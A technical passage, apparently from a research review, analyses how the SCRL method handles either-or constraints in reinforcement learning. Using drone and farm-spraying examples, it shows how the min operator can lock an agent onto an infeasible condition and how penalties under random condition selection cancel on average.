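Researchers used the device in reinforcement learning well before SCRL. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) scored each complete run by its robustness and used the score as the reward. It defines the score of "P or Q" as the larger of the two scores, and the score of "if P then Q" as the larger of Q's score and minus P's score. A simulated robot arm learned to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles, and a real Baxter robot learned to place toast. In the simulated tasks, the arm learned faster and reached higher robustness than with hand-written rewards.

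The formula for the first simulated task contains an implicit "or" in the word "eventually". An event happens eventually if it happens at step 1, or step 2, or any later step, so its score is a maximum over time. Many temporal-logic rewards therefore involve a long either-or choice even when the written rule has no explicit "or".

The definition has hardly changed since. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), a software library for computing robustness, treats "and" and "not" as basic and defines "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)". Since "not" flips the sign and "and" takes the minimum, the score is −min(−a, −b), which equals max(a, b), where a and b are the scores of A and B. The library also offers smooth approximations for training. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) applies the maximum to whole reward systems. It builds reward machines,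 which are small automata that give rewards as events occur, and the machine for "or" gives the larger of its two parts' totals. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the maximum after training. The agent learns estimates of how well each action serves each task, and to do "task 1 or task 2" it picks the action with the highest estimate for either.

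Zhang and colleagues cite four machine-learning papers from a different line of work for their own use of the min operator. They say these papers treat "or" as a minimum over loss functions or as a union of allowed sets. That description fits some of the papers better than others.

Nandwani and colleagues offer two formulas for "or". Each statement about a label gets a truth value between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the network assigns to it. The first formula takes the larger truth value. Since the violation is 1 minus the truth value, this is the same as taking the smaller violation, which is the min operator. The second formula adds the truth values and caps the total at 1. If the network gives "noun" a probability of 0.6 and "preposition" 0.4, the first formula leaves a violation of 0.4 and the second leaves none. The capped sum makes more sense here, because a word has only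 one part of speech and the two probabilities add up to 1. Adding can therefore encode "or" when the numbers measure truth rather than violation. But it works well in this example because the labels are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to 1, which is not true of amounts of pesticide.

*Query2box* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020) answers questions about large databases of facts, such as where Canadian winners of the Turing Award graduated. It represents every entity as a point in a geometric space and draws a box around the answers to a question. "And" is an intersection of boxes, which is also a box, but "or" is a union, and the union of two boxes in different places isn't a box. *Query2box* proves that representing arbitrary "or" questions with a single box would require a number of dimensions proportional to the number of entities. It therefore rewrites each question as a list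 of alternatives, gives each alternative its own box, and returns the entities nearest to any of the boxes. Ranking an entity by its nearest box amounts to taking a minimum, but this minimum combines finished answers, whereas the one in SCRL has to guide a policy toward a condition it doesn't yet meet.

A third cited paper, by Li and Srikumar, seems less relevant. According to the survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022), it builds rules into a network's structure by tying them to neurons with known meanings. These papers show that the min operator is a natural way to write "or", but they are weaker evidence that it is a good way to train an agent that must find out by trial which conditions it can meet.

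### How SCRL applies the minimum

The rule published by Zhang and colleagues picks the smallest penalty term (state weight times penalty factor) separately in each state. They describe this as giving priority to the least-violated condition, but for their own farm rule, picking the smallest term is not the same as picking the least-violated condition.

Write κ₁ for the factor on the cap for region 2 and κ₂ for the factor on the minimum for region 3. The coefficients give the cap a weight of 1 over region 2 and the minimum a weight of −1 over region 3, and both weights are 0 elsewhere. Assuming that the regions don't overlap, the terms are:

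| Drone is over | Term for the cap | Term for the minimum | Smallest term | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| region 2 | κ₁ | 0 | 0 | none |
| region 3 | 0 | −κ₂ | −κ₂ | bonus of κ₂ |
| anywhere else | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The factors are never negative, so the smallest term is always 0 when the drone is over region 2. The drone is therefore never penalized for spraying region 2, however far that region goes over its limit. The only signal is a bonus for spraying region 3.

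Suppose a policy sprays 400 units on region 2 and 500 on region 3. The violations are 100 and 300, so with a step size of 0.01 the factors after one round are 1 and 3. The cap on region 2 is the least-violated condition. Choosing it once for the whole policy would penalise the drone by 1 per step over region 2 and add no penalty over region 3. Choosing state by state instead removes the penalty over region 2 and rewards the drone by 3 per step over region 3. The drone could comply by spraying 100 units less on region 2, but training steers it toward spraying 300 units more on region 3, even though the experiment's reward favours using less.

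The bonus also continues after the policy complies. If region 2 gets 200 units and region 3 gets 500, the rule holds and κ₁ falls to zero. But κ₂ keeps growing until region 3 reaches 800, and the drone keeps collecting the bonus. The exactness proof applies to floored violations, so it doesn't carry over to penalty terms, which can be negative.

The same arithmetic gives odd results for other rules:

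- "Region 2 gets at most 300, or region 3 gets at most 300": the smallest term is 0 over both regions, so the agent gets no signal at all.
- "Region 2 gets at least 300, or region 3 gets at least 800": the agent gets a bonus over each region while that region is short, which pushes it to meet both conditions, as "and" would.

The medical rule follows the same pattern as the farm rule. The weights are ½ in the two low-demand regions and −⅓ in the three high-demand regions. When each state is evaluated separately, the agent therefore gets no penalty in the low-demand regions and a bonus of a third of the factor in the high-demand ones.

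All of this is calculated from the published formula, and Zhang and colleagues do not show whether their experimental code behaves this way. Their diagram of how the min operator fails shows the penalty term as a distance from the whole policy to each condition's allowed set, which suggests that the min is taken once per policy. If the code did this, the problems in the table would disappear. Anyone who implements the method should first decide whether to take the min once per policy, which is closer to what "least violated" means.

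### Why units matter

Changing a condition's units does not change whether a policy meets it, so the min operator still tests compliance exactly. But the units can change which violation is smallest, and therefore what the agent learns to do.

A drone flying at 5 m/s is 4 m/s above its slow limit and 5 m/s below its fast one. The slow condition has the smaller violation, so training slows the drone down. If an engineer records the slow condition in kilometres per hour, its violation becomes 14.4. The fast condition now has the smaller violation, so training speeds the drone up. The speed above which training accelerates the drone instead of slowing it drops from 5.5 m/s to about 3 m/s, although the rule and the drone are the same.

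The choice of units affects SCRL's penalty factors but not its state weights, because the weights have the same coefficients in the numerator and denominator. For example, multiplying both sides of ρ₂ ≤ 300 by 10 gives 10ρ₂ ≤ 3,000, which allows the same policies, but the violation is ten times larger and the factor grows ten times as fast. With one condition, this is the same as using a larger step size, and if training converges, it reaches the same factor. In an either-or constraint, rescaling a condition can change which one the agent works on.

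Units can even create a duality gap. Suppose that the slow limit is 4 m/s, so the drone can meet either condition. The best legal choice is to fly at 10 m/s, for a return of 30, since 4 m/s returns only 24. Put a single factor on the smaller of the two raw violations. With both in metres per second, a factor of 2 makes 10 m/s the best speed, as it should. Now record the slow condition in tens of metres per second, so that flying at 8 m/s exceeds the limit by 0.4 and not by 4. No factor makes 10 m/s the best speed any more. With factors below about 3.2, the drone does best at 7.7 to 8 m/s, which breaks both conditions. With larger factors, it does best at 11.2 m/s or more, which is legal but wasteful. The lowest ceiling is about 30.8, against a true optimum of 30. (Flooring the smaller violation at zero before applying the penalty repairs this example, provided the factor is above about 5.4.)

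Engineers can reduce the problem by dividing each violation by its limit, but this can change which violation is smaller. If region 2 gets 450 units and region 3 gets 600, region 2 has the smaller violation in units, because it is 150 over its cap while region 3 is 200 short of its minimum. But region 3 has the smaller violation in percentages, because it is 25% short while region 2 is 50% over. Dividing by the limit is also impossible for a fairness condition such as ρᵢ − ρⱼ ≤ 0, where the limit is zero.

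## How can the min operator steer an agent toward a condition it cannot meet?

Even with well-chosen units, the smallest violation shows only which condition the current policy is closest to meeting, not whether any policy could fully meet it. Zhang and colleagues favour the min operator because it encourages a policy to satisfy the "most attainable" condition, but they also explain how it can do the opposite.

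The min operator can mislead an agent when an either-or constraint has two conditions, A and B, and every available policy violates A while at least one meets B. If the current policy has a smaller penalty for A than for B, the min operator keeps A's penalty and drops B's, so training targets A. Training may reduce A's violation but can't eliminate it, and in the meantime nothing pushes the policy toward B.

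The paper's diagram of this failure shows penalties as distances. An ellipse contains all the available policies. The region where B holds overlaps the ellipse, and the region where A holds lies entirely outside it. The current policy is closer to A's region than to B's, so training moves the policy toward A. The caption calls the resulting policy sub-optimal, which understates the problem, because the policy meets neither condition and therefore breaks the rule.

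The argument proves that the failure is possible, but it contains no numbers, so it does not show how easily the failure happens or whether further training would undo it. The drone example is simple enough that both can be worked out.

### The drone's wrong turn

At a speed v between 1 and 10 m/s, the drone is v − 1 above its slow limit of 1 m/s and 10 − v below its fast limit of 10 m/s. Setting the reward aside for now, suppose that training changes the speed in small steps, each of which must reduce the smaller violation.

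| Starting speed | Above the slow limit | Below the fast limit | Smaller violation | What training does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1 | 8 | 1 | nothing | stays at 2 m/s, breaks the rule |
| 4 m/s | 3 | 6 | 3 | slows the drone | stops at 2 m/s, breaks the rule |
| 5 m/s | 4 | 5 | 4 | slows the drone | stops at 2 m/s, breaks the rule |
| 5.5 m/s | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | either | depends on the first step |
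| 6 m/s | 5 | 4 | 4 | speeds the drone up | reaches 10 m/s, obeys the rule |
| 8 m/s | 7 | 2 | 2 | speeds the drone up | reaches 10 m/s, obeys the rule |

From 4 m/s, the smaller violation falls from 3 to 1 as the drone slows to its minimum speed. To reach 10 m/s instead, the drone would have to pass through 5.5 m/s, where the smaller violation rises to 4.5, so a learner that only accepts improvements never gets there.

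The drone fails from every starting speed below 5.5 m/s and succeeds from every speed above it. If all starting speeds from 2 to 12 m/s are equally likely, it fails 35% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to train several times from different starting points. In *Trajectory Optimization for High-Dimensional Nonlinear Systems under STL Specifications*, Kurtz and Lin (2020) report that gradient-based methods for planning robot movements from temporal-logic scores are susceptible to local minima, where every small change makes the score worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. If their own planner finds no solution, the simplest step they suggest is to run it again from another initial guess. For the drone, three independent random starts would all fail only about 4% of the time. But the drone's policy is a single number, while a neural network has a great many, and there is no guarantee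 that random starting networks would spread so evenly over the possible behaviours.

### The measure and the search

The min operator's number is correct at every speed in the table. To see that it is also correct overall, imagine a larger table with one row for every available policy and one column for every condition, filled with violations floored at zero. The min operator takes the smallest entry in each row, and the ideal policy is the row where that entry is lowest. Alternatively, we could find the lowest entry in each column, which is the best that any policy can do on that condition alone, and then take the lowest of those. Both procedures find the smallest entry in the whole table, so

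min over policies of (min over conditions) = min over conditions of (min over policies).

The lowest value in the drone's slow column is 1, at 2 m/s, while its fast column is 0 at 10 m/s and above. A search that compared every speed would therefore find the minimum of 0. The infeasible condition could not mislead that search because its column contains no zero.

So the drone's failure depends on the combination of an infeasible condition, a learner that improves by small steps, and a starting speed on the wrong side of 5.5 m/s.

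Control engineers have independently run into the same problem. In *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026) give an example in which a controller picks a number u between −1 and 1 and tries to keep u² small. The rule requires u to be either between 1.5 and 2.5, which is out of reach, or between −1.5 and −0.5. They score the two options as ¼ − (u − 2)² and ¼ − (u + 1)², where zero or more means success. Whenever u is above 0.5, the unreachable option has the higher score. A solver that starts there can end up at u = 1, where that score is still −0.75, although u = −0.5 would satisfy the rule with the smallest possible u².

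The encoding in this example is a relative of the min operator. The solver picks weights that add up to one, and the weighted average of the two scores has to be at least zero. This is exact, because the best weighting puts everything on the higher score. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues go through three natural repairs and find that none of them is reliable:

- Allow a shortfall at first and then tighten the requirement. With equal weights, the best average score is −2, at u = 0.5. Any further tightening forces the solver to favour one option, but at that very point the two scores are equal, so nothing nearby indicates which is right.
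- Alternate between choosing the weights and improving u. From any start above 0.5, the solver chooses the unreachable option, moves toward it, and then has even more reason to choose it again.
- Start with all the weight on the reachable option. The solver is free to move the weight afterwards, and at u = 0.9 the unreachable option scores 2.4 points higher.

The alternating method is the closest to SCRL with the min operator, which also picks a condition, retrains the policy, and picks again.

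The failure also occurred in a simulation with three wheeled robots, each of which had to register at one of three charging stations. A robot had to stay out of a clearance zone until it had registered, and one of the stations was inside the zone. The researchers tried the exact encoding from two different starting paths. Both times, the solver steered the middle robot toward the station inside the zone and found no valid plan.

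They also measured how often the option that looks closest turns out to be impossible. For eight robots, they computed a rough preliminary path and ranked the options by how nearly the path satisfied each one. They then repeated this with slightly shifted start and goal positions. In 5 of 10 cases the top-ranked option was impossible, even though the program had already skipped options ruled out by simple geometry. This rate probably overstates the danger for a rule with two conditions, because each option in the experiment combined a station, a goal and a timetable for all eight robots, and so could be impossible in many more ways.

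A learner can also get stuck when there is no "or" and the goal is within reach. In *Keeping Your Distance* (2019), an agent rewarded based on its distance to the goal settled at a spot from which every small move took it farther from the goal. Once the researchers added a bonus for staying away from that spot, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Being stuck therefore doesn't prove that a condition is infeasible.

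If both conditions are feasible, the drone always complies in the simplified version of training above, but it may choose the option with the lower return because the min operator compares only distances to compliance. Suppose the slow limit is 4 m/s, as in the earlier example about units. Complying at 4 m/s then returns 24, and complying at 10 m/s returns 30. The two violations are now equal at 7 m/s, so training that only reduces the smaller violation sends every start between 4 and 7 m/s down to 4 m/s, which loses 6 points of return.

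### Do growing penalty factors correct the error?

SCRL compares penalty terms rather than raw violations, so earlier rounds also affect its choice. If the agent can never meet a condition, that condition's factor may grow until its penalty term is no longer the smallest, and the min operator then stops selecting it. Whether this happens depends on how fast the other condition's factor grows.

To keep the arithmetic clear, we assume that the algorithm makes one choice per policy and always penalises the condition with the smaller factor. We also give the drone a weaker battery, so its return is 4v − v²/2 and its best speed without a penalty is 4 m/s. Both factors start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and in each round the drone finds the exact best speed for its current penalty. If the factor on the slow condition is κ, that speed is 4 − κ m/s for κ up to 2, and 2 m/s for any larger κ.

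| Round | Speed | Above the slow limit | Below the fast limit | New slow factor | New fast factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 m/s | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2.8 m/s | 1.8 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 39.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 79.0 |

At 2 m/s, the slow factor grows by 0.1 per round and the fast factor by 0.8. The drone can't meet the slow condition, but the slow factor always remains the smaller of the two, and the gap between them widens with more training.

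The drone found the best possible speed in every round, so better optimisation within a round would not have helped. The algorithm fails because it chooses the condition before it retrains, using only the policies it has already tried. A different design would multiply the smaller violation by a single growing factor and let the drone compare all speeds under that penalty. At 2 m/s the drone would get a return of 6 minus the factor, and at 10 m/s it would get −10 with no penalty. Once the factor passed 16, after about 150 rounds, the drone would jump to 10 m/s and obey the rule. A drone that changed its speed in small steps would still be stuck at 2 m/s, however large the factor became.

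The table suggests a general rule. Suppose training has settled on a policy that violates the infeasible condition by a and the other condition by b. Let their current factors be κ_A and κ_B, with κ_A the smaller, and let the step size be β. After n more rounds with the same policy, the factors are

κ_A + nβa and κ_B + nβb.

The gap between κ_A and κ_B changes by β(b − a) in every round. If a is less than or equal to b, the gap never shrinks and the error is permanent. If a is greater than b, the gap shrinks, and the algorithm switches to the other condition after more than (κ_B − κ_A) / (β(a − b)) rounds. For the drone, a is 1 and b is 8, so the gap grows by 0.7 per round.

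The farm rule (at most 300 units for region 2, or at least 800 for region 3) can illustrate a switch. Suppose the drone can reach the farm only by crossing region 2, so that region 2 always gets at least 400 units and the cap cannot be met. The starting policy delivers 450 units to region 2 and 620 to region 3. The violations are 150 and 180, and with a step size of 0.01 the factors become 1.5 and 1.8, so training works on the cap. Suppose the drone responds by taking a shorter path across region 2 and a longer one over region 3, and now delivers 400 and 720 units. The cap's violation is now 100, the lowest it can go, while the other has fallen to 80.

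| Round | Units to regions 2 and 3 | Violations | New factors | Condition with the smaller factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 and 620 | 150 and 180 | 1.5 and 1.8 | cap on region 2 |
| 2 | 400 and 720 | 100 and 80 | 2.5 and 2.6 | cap on region 2 |
| 3 | 400 and 720 | 100 and 80 | 3.5 and 3.4 | minimum for region 3 |

After the third round, the algorithm starts rewarding time over region 3. As long as region 3 stays less than 100 units short, its factor grows more slowly than the cap's factor, so the algorithm doesn't switch back.

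The farm drone's work on the wrong condition happened to help with the right one. In the speed example, however, slowing down reduces one violation and increases the other by the same amount. If the infeasible condition has the smaller violation at the start, its violation stays smaller for as long as the drone keeps slowing down. Rules of the form "either very little or a lot" are therefore especially prone to this failure.

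Before the policy settles, the reward can still change the outcome. With the original slow limit of 1 m/s and the stronger battery, the return is 8v − v²/2, which is highest at 8 m/s. SCRL begins with a random policy, which in this example flies the drone at 4 m/s. With a step size of 0.1, the factors after one round are 0.3 for the slow condition and 0.6 for the fast one. The algorithm picks the slow condition, but the penalty is so weak that the drone's best speed only falls to 7.7 m/s. At that speed the violations are 6.7 and 2.3, which raises the factors to 0.97 and 0.83. The algorithm then switches to the fast condition, and the drone ends up at 10 m/s.

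Suppose the step size is 0.5 instead of 0.1, with the same rule, reward and start. The first factors are 1.5 and 3, and the drone flies at 6.5 m/s. The next are 4.25 and 4.75, so the slow condition still has the smaller factor, and the larger penalty brings the speed down to 3.75 m/s. Two rounds later the drone reaches 2 m/s and stays there.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for adjustable factors over fixed penalties, partly because the step size affects only how well training solves a problem, whereas a fixed penalty weight changes which problem is solved. In their test, a classifier had to assign one category an average probability of at least 70%. Adjustable factors met this requirement with 15 of 20 step sizes, while none of the same 20 values worked as a fixed weight. Their argument concerns constraints that must all hold, but when an algorithm uses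 the factors to choose between conditions, the step size can also determine which condition the agent pursues, and so whether it ever obeys the rule.

### What to record during training

An engineer who records only the smaller violation could easily miss this. In the weak-battery example, that number falls from 3 to 1 and then levels off, much as it would in a healthy run close to finishing. The failing run can even look better, since the smaller violation is 1 for the drone stuck at 2 m/s and 2 for a drone at 8 m/s on its way to 10.

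Averages and tolerances hide the problem further. If nine runs out of ten comply exactly and the tenth is stuck at 2 m/s, the average violation is 0.1 m/s. Ramirez and colleagues mention that practitioners often tolerate small violations, which is reasonable when a policy stays just outside a limit it could meet. Tolerating the 0.1 m/s average would be a mistake here, because in the tenth run the drone is 1 m/s above the 1 m/s limit and cannot get closer to it.

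Penalty factors that grow without limit are also easy to misread. Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating such growth as a sign that a constraint is impossible to meet. In the drone's case, both factors grow without limit, and the one on the feasible condition grows eight times as fast as the other, so an engineer who deleted the condition with the faster-growing factor would delete the only one the drone can meet.

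Growth in a condition's factor is evidence about what the agent can do only if training was working on that condition at the time. Between rounds 12 and 100, the slow factor rose from 2.2 to 11 and the algorithm applied it in every round, yet the violation stayed at 1. That is good evidence that the drone can't do any better on the slow condition. The fast factor rose from 8.6 to 79, but the algorithm never applied it, so its growth isn't evidence of whether the drone can fly fast.

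The training log should therefore record each condition's violation and factor in every round, along with the condition the algorithm chose. The warning sign is that the chosen condition's violation has levelled off above zero while its factor keeps rising, and the algorithm never chooses the other condition. With such a log, the drone's problem would have been visible soon after round 12.

The pattern is still only a warning, since the learner may be stuck at a local minimum on the way to a condition it could meet. Kurtz and Lin likewise caution that a solution may exist even when their planner finds none. An engineer with a complete model of the environment can get a firmer answer. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe an algorithm for problems with finitely many states and known transition probabilities.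 It alternates between improving the policy and moving the result to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints, and it keeps a running total of the difference between the two. If no policy satisfies the constraints, the difference never disappears. The algorithm can then detect that the problem is infeasible and return a policy that violates the constraints as little as possible. It requires a convex set of constraints, which an either-or rule generally doesn't provide, but an engineer could apply it to each linear condition separately.

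Zhang and colleagues report a separate violation for each condition in some of their tasks. Their medical priority rule requires adequate supply or, failing that, equal shares. An agent trained without constraints had a violation of 7.0 for equal shares and 125.1 for adequate supply, so equal shares looked much closer. Yet the SCRL agent, which picks conditions at random, met the adequate supply condition, with a violation of 0.0, and finished with 24.8 for equal shares. For the version of SCRL that uses the min operator, they report only a single combined violation, so readers can't tell whether a run that broke the rule was pursuing a condition it could never meet.

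## Does choosing a condition at random solve the problem?

To counter the min operator's failure, Zhang and colleagues have SCRL draw a condition at random instead of always penalising the one with the smallest penalty term. A condition that looks far out of reach then still gets an occasional turn. Their Algorithm 3 calculates the penalty term for one either-or constraint in one state:

1. Take the constraint's J conditions, the current state and the conditions' penalty factors, κ₁ to κ_J.
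2. If any factor is zero, return a penalty of 0 and stop.
3. Otherwise, add up the inverses of the factors: u = 1/κ₁ + … + 1/κ_J.
4. Give each condition j the probability pⱼ = (1/κⱼ) / u.
5. Draw one condition with these probabilities and return its penalty term, which is its factor times its weight in this state.

If the cap in the farm rule (at most 300 units for region 2, or at least 800 for region 3) has a factor of 1 and the minimum has a factor of 3, the inverses are 1 and 1/3. The draw therefore picks the cap with probability 3/4 and the minimum with probability 1/4. Picking the cap subtracts 1 from the drone's reward for each step over region 2, while picking the minimum adds 3 for each step over region 3.

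Zhang and colleagues explain that this prioritizes conditions that are closer to being met, while the agent still explores the others because their probabilities are never zero.

Step 2 of Algorithm 3 prevents a division by zero, and it also stops the bonus once the cap's factor has fallen to zero. Under the published min rule, a drone that complied by giving region 2 only 200 units kept collecting a bonus over region 3. The random version therefore differs from the min version in two ways, and if it performs better, stopping the bonus may be part of the reason.

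The switch can be slow because it depends on the factor, not on the current violation. Suppose the zone-crossing drone, which must fly at 1 m/s or less or at 10 m/s or more, reaches 12 m/s with a factor of 16 on the fast condition. With a step size of 0.1, the factor falls by 0.2 per round, so the penalties continue for 80 more rounds.

### The average effect of the draw

A condition's contribution to the average penalty is its probability times its penalty term. The probability contains 1/κⱼ and the penalty term contains κⱼ, so the factor cancels:

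pⱼ × κⱼ × wⱼ(s) = wⱼ(s) / u,

where wⱼ(s) is the condition's weight in state s. Adding up the contributions gives

expected penalty in state s = (w₁(s) + … + w_J(s)) / u.

Every condition's weight is multiplied by the same number, 1/u. A condition with a small factor comes up often, but each time it applies only a small penalty, and the two effects offset each other exactly. On the farm, the cap contributes 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 and the minimum contributes 1/4 × 3 = 0.75. The priority that Zhang and colleagues describe is real if we count draws, but it disappears from the total push on the policy. (This follows from the published formula. The paper doesn't work out the average, and the experimental code may differ.)

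The common strength 1/u is easy to bound. Let m be the smallest factor. One of the terms in u is 1/m, so u is at least 1/m. None of the J terms is larger than 1/m, so u is at most J/m. Therefore

m/J ≤ 1/u ≤ m.

With factors of 1 and 3, the strength must lie between 0.5 and 1, and it is 0.75. Raising the larger factor from 3 to 300 only increases the strength to about 0.997. The upper bound also means that the off switch causes no sudden jump on average, because the strength is already close to zero by the time a factor reaches zero. The lower bound means that if every condition stays violated by at least some fixed amount, the strength grows without limit.

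So while the switch is on, choosing a condition at random is on average the same as adding the penalties for all the conditions with one shared factor, and adding penalties is how one encodes "and".

The cancellation is a consequence of drawing in proportion to 1/κ, and other choices would behave differently. Suppose the drone is flying at 2 m/s, where its violations are 1 and 8, and its factors are also 1 and 8:

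| Rule for the draw | Chance of slow, fast | Average push to slow down, speed up | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal chances | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.50, 4.00 | 3.50 faster |
| proportional to 1/κ (SCRL) | 8/9, 1/9 | 0.89, 0.89 | none |
| proportional to 1/κ² | 64/65, 1/65 | 0.98, 0.12 | 0.86 slower |
| always the smallest factor (min) | 1, 0 | 1.00, 0 | 1.00 slower |

Choosing between the conditions with equal chances favours the one that is further from being met. SCRL's rule favours neither on average, and a steeper rule would favour the nearer one. But a steeper rule would also bring back some of the pull toward the slow condition, which the drone cannot meet.

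### When the pushes help and when they cancel

On the farm, the drone loses 0.75 per step over region 2 and gains 0.75 per step over region 3. Training therefore both discourages it from spraying region 2 and encourages it to spray region 3, although either change alone could satisfy the rule. This can waste pesticide, but it also protects against the failure of the min operator.

Random selection repairs the failure in the case where, again, region 2 always gets at least 400 units, so the cap is infeasible, and region 3 gets 650. The violations are 100 and 150. If the algorithm always works on the condition with the smaller factor, it works on the cap forever. With random selection and a step size of 0.01, the factors after n rounds are n and 1.5n, which gives a common strength of 0.6n. The reward in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is −0.1/(1 + speed) per step, so the drone never loses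 more than 0.1 per step. After one round, the bonus of 0.6 already exceeds that loss, and the drone has a reason to stay over region 3 until the minimum is met.

Random choice works less well for the zone-crossing drone. Its conditions are v ≤ 1 and −v ≤ −10, so one penalty grows with speed and the other shrinks. With the shared strength, the average penalty is (v − v)/u, which is zero at every speed. For example, at 2 m/s, the algorithm picks the slow condition eight times in nine and pushes with a force of 1, and picks the fast condition one time in nine and pushes the other way with a force of 8.

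So on average, the drone trains as if there were no rule. It settles at 4 m/s with the weaker battery from the earlier example and at 8 m/s with the stronger one, and both speeds break both conditions. Random selection frees the drone from its minimum speed, but on average it doesn't push the drone toward 10 m/s. More training doesn't help, because the opposing pushes grow together. Changing the units doesn't help either, because it alters the odds of each draw but not the weights.

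The same thing happens with any rule that requires either a little or a lot of one quantity, such as "region 2 gets at most 300 units or at least 800".

Compound rules can produce partial cancellation. In the farm's priority rule, each of the six clauses pairs a supply condition (at least 300 units in region 1, 3 or 4) with one half of the equation (region 3 gets as much as regions 1 and 4 together). If all three regions have received 100 units, regions 1 and 4 are ahead of region 3, so only the half that caps their combined share is violated. Assume the three supply factors are equal, the other half's factor is zero, and the common strength in each active clause is c. Summing the weights over the clauses gives:

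| Drone is over | From the three supply conditions | From the violated half of the equation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| region 1 | −c | 3 × c/3 = +c | 0 |
| region 4 | −c | 3 × c/3 = +c | 0 |
| region 3 | −c | 3 × (−c/3) = −c | −2c |

A negative total is a bonus, and the drone gets one only over region 3, even though all three regions are 200 units short. Once region 3 has more supply than the other two and the factors have adjusted, the other half of the equation determines the bonus, which moves to regions 1 and 4. Alternating in this way can bring all three regions up to an adequate supply, so partial cancellation is not necessarily harmful.

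### Can the noise get the drone unstuck?

Even when the pushes average zero, they still vary randomly, by an amount that depends on how often the algorithm draws. SCRL's training loop calculates the penalty separately for every step of a run. When two pushes are exactly opposed, one draw has a standard deviation of √(κ₁κ₂), which is about 2.8 for factors of 1 and 8. An unconstrained agent's run on the farm lasted 800 steps, and the average push over 800 independent draws would have a standard deviation of 0.1. Moving the weak-battery drone from 4 to 10 m/s takes a steady push of 6. Factors 60 times as large would produce pushes of that size, but they would point the wrong way about as often as the right way.

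Random weights have some support in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and training adds up their losses. *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting* (2021) proves, under convexity assumptions, that random loss weights can help training escape sharp local minima better than equal weights do. This result is relevant because SCRL's draw amounts to an equal-strength sum plus noise. But that kind of noise removes only narrow minima. The weak-battery drone's preference for 4 m/s is a broad, smooth peak in its return, equivalent to a wide minimum in loss, so the noise does not remove it.

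If the algorithm drew one condition per round and the drone fully retrained on it, the outcome would be different. With the weaker battery, a step size of 0.1 and factors of 2 and 16, the drone trains for slow flight eight times in nine and ends up at 2 m/s. One time in nine it trains for fast flight, reaches 12 m/s and obeys the rule, though the next round will probably undo this. A slow round adds 0.1 to the first factor and 0.8 to the second, which leaves the odds unchanged. A fast round changes the factors to 3.1 and 15.8, which raises the chance of another fast round from 11% to 16%. The average chance of a fast round keeps rising and passes one half after about 300 rounds.

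So one draw per round would slowly lead this drone out of the trap, but its policy would swing violently along the way. This also works only if the drone retrains completely in each round. If it takes only a small step each time, the pushes average out across rounds and cancel again. A later paper with the same lead author as SCRL, *Situational-Constrained Multi-Agent Coordination through Correlated Equilibria* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), replaces random selection with a smooth formula so that training doesn't switch between objectives.

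### Why the convergence proof doesn't carry over

SCRL's convergence proof covers only a single condition. It relies on a theorem from *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, which assumes that every local minimum of the expected cost is feasible. This means that if no small change to the policy can reduce the cost, the policy must already obey the limit. That paper calls this the minimal requirement for guaranteeing that a gradient method reaches a feasible policy under a general constraint.

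The assumption is reasonable for many single limits. In the paper's example, a robot with a cap on its average torque (the turning force in its joints) can always comply by applying none. The assumption fails for the drone, because under the min operator 2 m/s is a local minimum that breaks the rule. Without the assumption, the paper guarantees only that training reaches some stationary point, which may not satisfy the constraint. The constraint then acts only as a preference, and the largest factor the engineer allows sets its strength.

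Random selection also does not fit the theorem, which concerns one fixed cost and a penalty factor that rises while that cost is over its limit. On average, SCRL's draw penalises one fixed cost, the sum of the conditions' weights, but the strength of the penalty depends on each condition's separate history. For the farm rule, that cost is region 2's total minus region 3's, a difference the rule does not limit. For the drone, it is zero. Even if training converged, the theorem would not show whether the policy obeyed the either-or rule.

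### Choosing among outputs that already comply

Selection is much safer when every option is guaranteed by design to satisfy the constraint. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network whose output layer has one branch for each condition. Suppose the output x has to satisfy x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2. Let z be the network's raw output and g a function that is never negative. One branch returns g(z) + 2, which is always at least 2, and the other returns −g(−z) − 2, which is always at most −2.

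A categorical variable, which takes one value from a fixed list, selects the branch. Training adjusts its probabilities along with the rest of the network, according to how well each branch fits the data. In their experiments, Hoernle and colleagues calculated the loss for every branch and weighted it by the branch's probability, which avoided the noise of random draws. The output obeys the rule whichever branch is selected, though a poor choice can make it less accurate.

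The MultiplexNet paper tested its method on photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 families such as trees. The rule required the network to be confident about one family, whichever it was, which makes it a 20-way "or". MultiplexNet satisfied the rule on every image, compared with 85.8% of images for a network trained with a penalty for breaking it and 83.8% for an ordinary network. MultiplexNet also identified the right family slightly more often than the penalty method (85.4% against 84.3%), though it was a little worse at naming the exact class.

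A network that learns which condition to select can still do badly from some starting values. In another experiment, the categorical variable selected among 100 possible sums of handwritten digits, and the network was trained without labels. The results depended on the network's starting values, so Hoernle and colleagues reported the five best runs, judged by the loss on held-out images.

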